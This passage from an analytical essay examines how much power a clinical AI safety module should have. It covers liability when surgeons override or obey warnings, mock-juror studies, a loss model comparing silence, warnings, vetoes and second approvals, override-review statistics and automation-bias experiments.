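A little arithmetic shows how this could change her decision. As before, *p* is the chance of a catastrophic bleed if she operates and *q* the chance of an equally bad one if she waits, so the patient does better with the operation when *p* is smaller than *q*. Let *L*o be the chance that she is found liable for a bleed after overriding the warning, and *L*w the chance that she is found liable for a bleed after obeying it. A surgeon who cared only about her own legal risk would operate when *p* × *L*o is smaller than *q* × *L*w, which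 means

*p* < *q* × (*L*w / *L*o).

Suppose *L*o is 60% and *L*w is 30%. With *p* at 7%, the patient benefits from the operation whenever *q* is above 7%, but operating lowers the surgeon's legal risk only when *q* is above 14%. If *q* is 10%, the warning gives her a legal reason to withhold an operation that the patient needs. The module can still only warn, but if the surgeon is frightened enough of being sued, its warning has the effect of a veto. These figures are invented, and the real effect should be smaller because most surgeons care about more than lawsuits.

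Obeying the AI also carries legal risk. Hashimoto and colleagues write that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, because doctors have to verify critical information themselves. A surgeon who cancels a necessary operation over a warning that a competent colleague would have recognised as wrong could be negligent. They add that AI has little formal precedent, so nobody can yet assign realistic values to *L*o and *L*w.

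### What mock jurors decided

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four short stories about a doctor who receives treatment advice from an AI. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was always harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

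Hashimoto and colleagues also highlight the second result, that rejecting an AI's advice to depart from standard care did not make clinicians safer from liability. This matters for a safety module because, if clipping is the standard treatment and the module objects, the surgeon might expect the standard of care to protect her when she overrides it.

A newer experiment tested something closer to an ignored alarm. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, so the AI's disagreement alone made people harsher.

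Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient, at least in the brain bleed case. A hospital could therefore store the module's false-alarm rate next to every logged warning. A jury would be less likely to find a logged bleed warning damning if it learned that five out of six such warnings are wrong. A soft stop that records the surgeon's reason for proceeding should also help her, provided the reason is more informative than "clinically indicated".

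These experiments don't show what a court would do. The participants read a short account, without a jury's deliberation or days of expert testimony. The radiologists had also missed a disease that the AI flagged, whereas a surgeon in the aneurysm case would go ahead despite the AI's warning to stop. People might judge the surgeon more harshly because she would cause the injury herself, but neither experiment tested this.

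### Harm from a delay and harm after an override

Hashimoto and colleagues divide potential liability among developers, hospitals and clinicians. The table applies their division to a safety module. It lists arguments a patient's lawyer might make, not settled law.

| What happened | Against the developer | Against the hospital | Against the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| The module paused treatment and nobody answered | It designed no safe fallback action | It had nobody available to answer, or turned a warning into a hard stop | She saw the request and forgot it |
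| The clinician overrode a correct warning | The warning gave no reason, or was one of hundreds of false ones | It knew about the false alarms and did nothing | She had no good reason to proceed |
| The clinician obeyed a wrong warning | It did not test the module properly or disclose its limits | It used the module on patients it was not built for | A competent colleague would have noticed the mistake |

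More than one party may be at fault. In the Philadelphia trial, distracted clinicians and software that sent no reminder probably both contributed to the delays. Contracts can also shift the cost. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that companies that supply an AI may disclaim liability or make the hospital cover their losses.

Jones and Bramstedt's rule that ultimate accountability stays with the surgeon works best when she has made a decision, so it works badly for a delay she never heard about. If the module holds a drug at 3 a.m. and alerts a doctor who has left for the night, that doctor has neither overridden nor obeyed it. The developer and the hospital are more sensible defendants, because they chose how the message would travel and what would happen if nobody answered.

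The log has to show whether a warning reached the clinician, as well as whether the software sent it. After the infant's death in Penda's first study, the records were not enough to establish whether a warning had arrived. A court missing the same evidence could not tell a clinician who ignored a warning from one who never received it.

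## When a limit protects patients and when it harms them

Unlike a court, which examines one warning after the event, a hospital has to set the limit on the module's power before anyone knows which warnings will be right. A small mathematical model can show what that choice depends on. The model is not from a published study, and its first numbers are invented.

### Silence, a warning or a veto

Of the actions that the module flags, a share *q* is truly harmful and the rest are necessary. (*q* is not the chance that an untreated aneurysm bleeds.) Each harmful action that goes ahead does harm *H* to a patient, and withholding a necessary one does harm *C*. After a warning, clinicians still go ahead with a harmful action with probability *o* and abandon a necessary one with probability *d*.

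| Response | Expected loss per flag |
|---|---|
| No module | *qH* |
| Warning | *qoH* + (1 − *q*)*dC* |
| Veto | (1 − *q*)*C* |

Suppose *o* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, so that clinicians heed half of the correct warnings and a tenth of the false ones. A veto then does less harm than a warning when

*q* / (1 − *q*) > (1 − *d*)*C* / (*oH*) = 1.8 × *C* / *H*.

If the two harms are equal, *q* has to exceed 64%. If a harmful action is ten times as bad as a withheld treatment, *q* only has to exceed about 15%.

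A warning can also do more harm than no warning, when *q* / (1 − *q*) is below *dC* / ((1 − *o*)*H*). With the same numbers, this happens when *q* is below 17% if the harms are equal, and below 2% if *H* is ten times *C*. Below these thresholds, the harm from needed treatments that clinicians give up is greater than the harm they prevent by stopping harmful ones.

The module in the earlier false-alert example was right in 18 of 116 cases, so *q* is 15.5%. The table shows its loss per 100 flags, in units of *C*.

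| | No module | Warning | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = *C* | 15.5 | 16.2 | 84.5 |
| *H* = 3*C* | 46.6 | 31.7 | 84.5 |
| *H* = 10*C* | 155.2 | 86.0 | 84.5 |

Silence is best in the top row, a warning is best in the middle row, and a veto is best by a small margin in the bottom row. The module's accuracy is the same in all three rows, so accuracy alone can't determine how much power it should have.

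Warnings also depend on clinicians to tell good ones from bad. If *o* + *d* = 1, clinicians drop harmful and necessary actions at the same rate, and for any *q*, either silence or a veto does at least as well as a warning.

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a study by Dai and Singh in which an AI worked best as a gatekeeper for low-risk patients and as a second opinion for high-risk ones. For some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, results were better without the AI.

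### The cost of a second opinion

A hard stop with a third party's approval falls between a warning and a veto, but patients pay for it in waiting time. Suppose the second person lets through 10% of harmful actions and refuses 5% of necessary ones, and the wait costs each patient who needs the treatment *D*. The expected loss per flag is then

0.10*qH* + (1 − *q*)(0.05*C* + *D*).

With equal harms and the same clinicians as before, approval is the best of the four responses over a wide range of *q* if waiting does little harm. When *D* is a tenth of *C*, approval is best for any *q* between 14% and 89%. The range shrinks to between 53% and 82% when *D* is half of *C*, and approval is never best when *D* is nine-tenths of *C*. A hospital that can answer within minutes can therefore justify far more of these stops than one where, as in Philadelphia, an order may wait for days.

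*Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024) describes a stop of this kind in a Saudi hospital network. The network introduced it after a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse all bypassed an allergy alert and the patient was harmed. If a doctor orders a drug that has already caused the patient a severe reaction, such as anaphylaxis, a second prescriber must now co-sign the order. The system then automatically adds an order for an anaphylaxis kit, which should reduce *H* if the approval was a mistake.

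The designers voted to limit the stop to exact ingredient matches. A broader rule would also have covered related drugs, and many of those flags would have been wrong. Patients allergic to penicillin, for example, can usually take many cephalosporins, a related group of antibiotics. Barring every anti-inflammatory painkiller because of a reaction to one could push patients towards opioids. In the model's terms, the narrow rule keeps *q* high and avoids cases where *C* is large.

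Abu Esba and colleagues had no results yet and planned to monitor the system for two years. They intended to count approvals and refusals and check what happened to patients whose orders were cancelled. Judging by the model, they should also measure waiting time, which isn't on their list.

### What reviews of overrides show

A veto and a warning lead to different results only when a clinician would have overridden the warning. In those cases, the veto prevents wrong overrides but blocks justified ones. Let *w* be the share of overrides that are wrong, *H* the average harm from a wrong override, and *C* the average harm from blocking a justified one. The veto does less harm than the warning when *wH* is greater than (1 − *w*)*C*. If *H* and *C* are equal, more than half of the overrides must be wrong to meet this condition. If *H* is ten times *C*, more than one in eleven must be wrong.

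A hospital can therefore use reviews of overrides to compare a veto with a warning without estimating *q*, *o* and *d* separately. It needs the separate estimates only to decide whether a warning is better than no warning.

All three values come from one study of the emergency department at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, where drug alerts appear as a line of text that nobody has to answer. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review 382 of these alerts. Only 28 were clinically relevant (*q* = 7.3%). Physicians wrongly ignored 15 of those 28 (*o* = 54%) and responded inappropriately to eight of the other 354 (*d* = 2.3%).

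A veto would have stopped the 15 wrong overrides but also 340 justified ones, so it would be worthwhile only if *H* were at least about 23 times *C*. The case for a passive notice over no notice is also weak, with 13 correct responses to good alerts and eight wrong responses to bad ones. The reviewers couldn't classify another six responses. If all six were wrong, the notice did slightly more harm than good when *H* and *C* are equal.

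These figures cover only some of the hospital's alerts. Park and colleagues chose 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, and left out drug interactions. Their reviewers also agreed only moderately about the alerts and even less about the responses.

The study also found that computer logs can miss overrides. According to the logs, physicians dropped 182 of the 382 orders, but the review implies that they reissued about 155 of these within 48 hours. Researchers who rely on logs, or who track an order for only ten minutes as the Philadelphia researchers did, can count a postponed override as a success.

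Other reviews found a larger share of wrong overrides. In a study of adults in six intensive care units led by Wong (2018), about four in five overrides were appropriate, according to a summary by CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals. The inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with an actual or potential injury from the drug, so the reviewers' judgements bore some relation to danger. In primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 338 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts were appropriate. The researchers sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, who may not be typical.

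*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. In one study of outpatient alerts about drug doses for patients with poor kidney function, only 29.4% of overrides were appropriate.

| Overrides reviewed | Appropriate | A veto does less harm than a warning if *H* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, Seoul | 96% | 23 × *C* |
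| Intensive care | About 80% | 4 × *C* |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 68% | 2.1 × *C* |
| Doses and kidney function, outpatients | 29% | 0.4 × *C* |

The kidney alerts look like the best candidates for a stronger response. A doctor who has to correct the dose can usually still give the drug, so *C* should be small as well. But a hospital can't assume these figures apply to its own alerts. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interactions alone, partly because the alerts and the reviewers' criteria differed. Each hospital would have to review a sample of its own overrides, separately for each kind of alert.

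### How often clinicians follow bad advice

Override reviews give little information about *d* because they mostly cover clinicians who went ahead. Experiments on automation bias can provide that information, since the researchers know when the AI is wrong.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports the study that most closely matches the model. In it, 259 American clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, using written cases based on real ones. An AI estimated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each of which needs its own treatment. On the conditions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the correct treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% after seeing its predictions. They missed needed treatments 31% of the time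 alone and 41% with the AI. Wrong advice therefore led clinicians to miss about 10 of every 69 needed treatments that they would otherwise have given, which puts *d* at roughly 14%.

Jabbour and colleagues also tested an AI that withheld its doubtful predictions and told the clinician that "the model defers to you." Unneeded treatment fell back to the level of clinicians working alone, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent.

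When an AI hands a decision to clinicians, they may become less likely to treat, even if the AI gives no advice. This matters for any module that escalates to a human, including the Thurzos'. Decisions not to treat rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 among those who had, though the group that had used one also included more physicians. Everyone did the unaided cases first, so fatigue or practice could explain part of the change, and nobody was treating a real patient.

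Estimates from other tasks vary widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. The changes from right to wrong make up 7% of all assessments, but this rate isn't quite *d*, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right.

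Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output. Half of them received ChatGPT advice that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than those of physicians who received sound advice. That difference is an average over all six cases, so it was presumably larger on the three with errors.

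The most worrying figures come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced readers lost about 45% of their correct answers. If *d* is 0.45, *o* is still 0.5 and the harms are equal, a warning is the best response only when *q* is between about 47% and 52%. A suggested rating probably steers a reader more than a warning would, so 0.45 is closer to an upper limit for *d* than to a typical value.

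Making a warning harder to dismiss may increase *d* as well as reduce *o*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A soft stop that demands a written reason likewise adds effort for a doctor who is right to proceed.

Showing clinicians how far to trust each piece of advice may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show whether the traffic light or the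 general accuracy figure helped more.

### Harm that no flag covers

The loss model covers only actions that someone proposes and the module flags, so it leaves out treatments that nobody orders. A veto can only block orders, so if omissions make up 80% of severe errors, roughly as in the AI advice that Wu and colleagues tested, even a perfect veto would prevent only the other 20%. A warning that points out missing treatments could prevent as many errors by getting clinicians to correct a quarter of the omissions.

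The 80% figure may be too high, because Wu and colleagues' automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the AI had only implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up. On the other hand, an error counted as severe only if three physicians all rated it severe.

Gringras found the same imbalance with a different method. On the benchmark's scale, Claude Opus averaged 0.79 for harm from omission and 0.16 for harm from commission, and GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 and 0.09. He had ranked these two models as the most safety-trained. A module that could only block their advice would have prevented little harm. However, GPT-5.2's omission result was not statistically significant in his preregistered analysis (*p* = 0.08).

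### When the module knows better

A cap is hardest to defend when the module is more accurate than the person it warns. Suppose 90% of its flags are correct, clinicians override half of the correct warnings (*o* = 0.5) and follow a tenth of the false ones (*d* = 0.1), and both errors do equal harm. For every 100 flags, clinicians override 45 correct warnings and nine false ones, and follow one false one. The loss with a warning is therefore 46, and most of it comes from the final say that is meant to protect patients. With a veto the loss is 10, because all ten false flags are enforced.

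In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested whether physicians diagnosed written cases better with a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

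Wu and colleagues have since run a larger test with a newer model. They asked 101 generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each, some with GPT-5.4, some with any tool they liked and some without AI. AI help improved the plans, but physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the AI per case and often left out good advice it had given.

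Afroogh and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern across 106 experiments in and outside medicine. When the AI was better than the humans, the two together did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone. When the humans were better, adding the AI improved their performance by nearly as much.

But giving the AI a veto only lets it block actions, which is different from having it work alone. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study also contributed good ideas that the AI had missed. If they had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the AI as they used it. This supports getting clinicians to take more advice, but only partly supports letting the AI overrule them.

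The test cases also gave the AI and the physicians the same written facts. Wu and colleagues added details to some cases to make them answerable. In a real clinic, the doctor may know that the "allergy" in the record was a childhood stomach upset, or that the patient would rather risk surgery than live with an aneurysm. Zhao describes a related problem for AI trained on hospital records, where the sickest patients get different treatments "for reasons incompletely captured in the record." *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks, not from consultations as they unfold.

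This reply is strong when the decision depends on such facts and weak when the doctor has forgotten an interaction. A hospital could find out which is more common by asking clinicians why they overrode a warning and checking how often the reason was something missing from the record. Reviewers who see only the chart will miss some of these reasons and count too many overrides as mistakes. The clinician could also enter the missing fact and have the module recalculate. If the warning remains, the clinician has less reason to dismiss it.

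A second AI could give its opinion faster than a second doctor. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing their own work. However, a second model that reads the same record also lacks any facts left out of it, so it can catch the first model's mistakes more easily than it can recognise a justified exception.

### Which actions suit a veto

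A veto is appropriate when an action is very dangerous, almost never justified and reliably detected, and when there is time to appeal. The danger makes *H* large, and *q* is high when justified exceptions are rare and the module detects the danger reliably. Time to appeal keeps *C* small, because someone can correct a wrong entry in the record or have the rule changed before the patient is harmed.

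An action has to meet all four conditions. Clipping the aneurysm and leaving it alone could both be catastrophic, so *H* and *C* are about equal and the module would need to be right about 64% of the time. Its confidence is low and the anatomy is unusual, so there is no basis for assuming it is that accurate.

| Action | Grave | Almost never justified | Reliably detected | Time to appeal | Suitable response |
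|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin for acne in pregnancy | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a pregnancy test | Yes | Veto |
| A drug that has caused this patient a severe allergic reaction | Yes | Usually | If the record is right | Not always | Fast approval by a second prescriber |
| Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Yes | No | Yes | Not always | Warning and a pharmacist's call |
| Clipping the aneurysm | Yes | No | No | Not always | Warning with the reasons and the uncertainty |

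The ratings are judgements, and a hospital might reasonably change some of them. After introducing each veto, it should also review the blocked orders that prescribers still wanted. If *H* is ten times *C* and more than ten of those orders were justified for every harmful one, the hospital should replace the veto with a warning.
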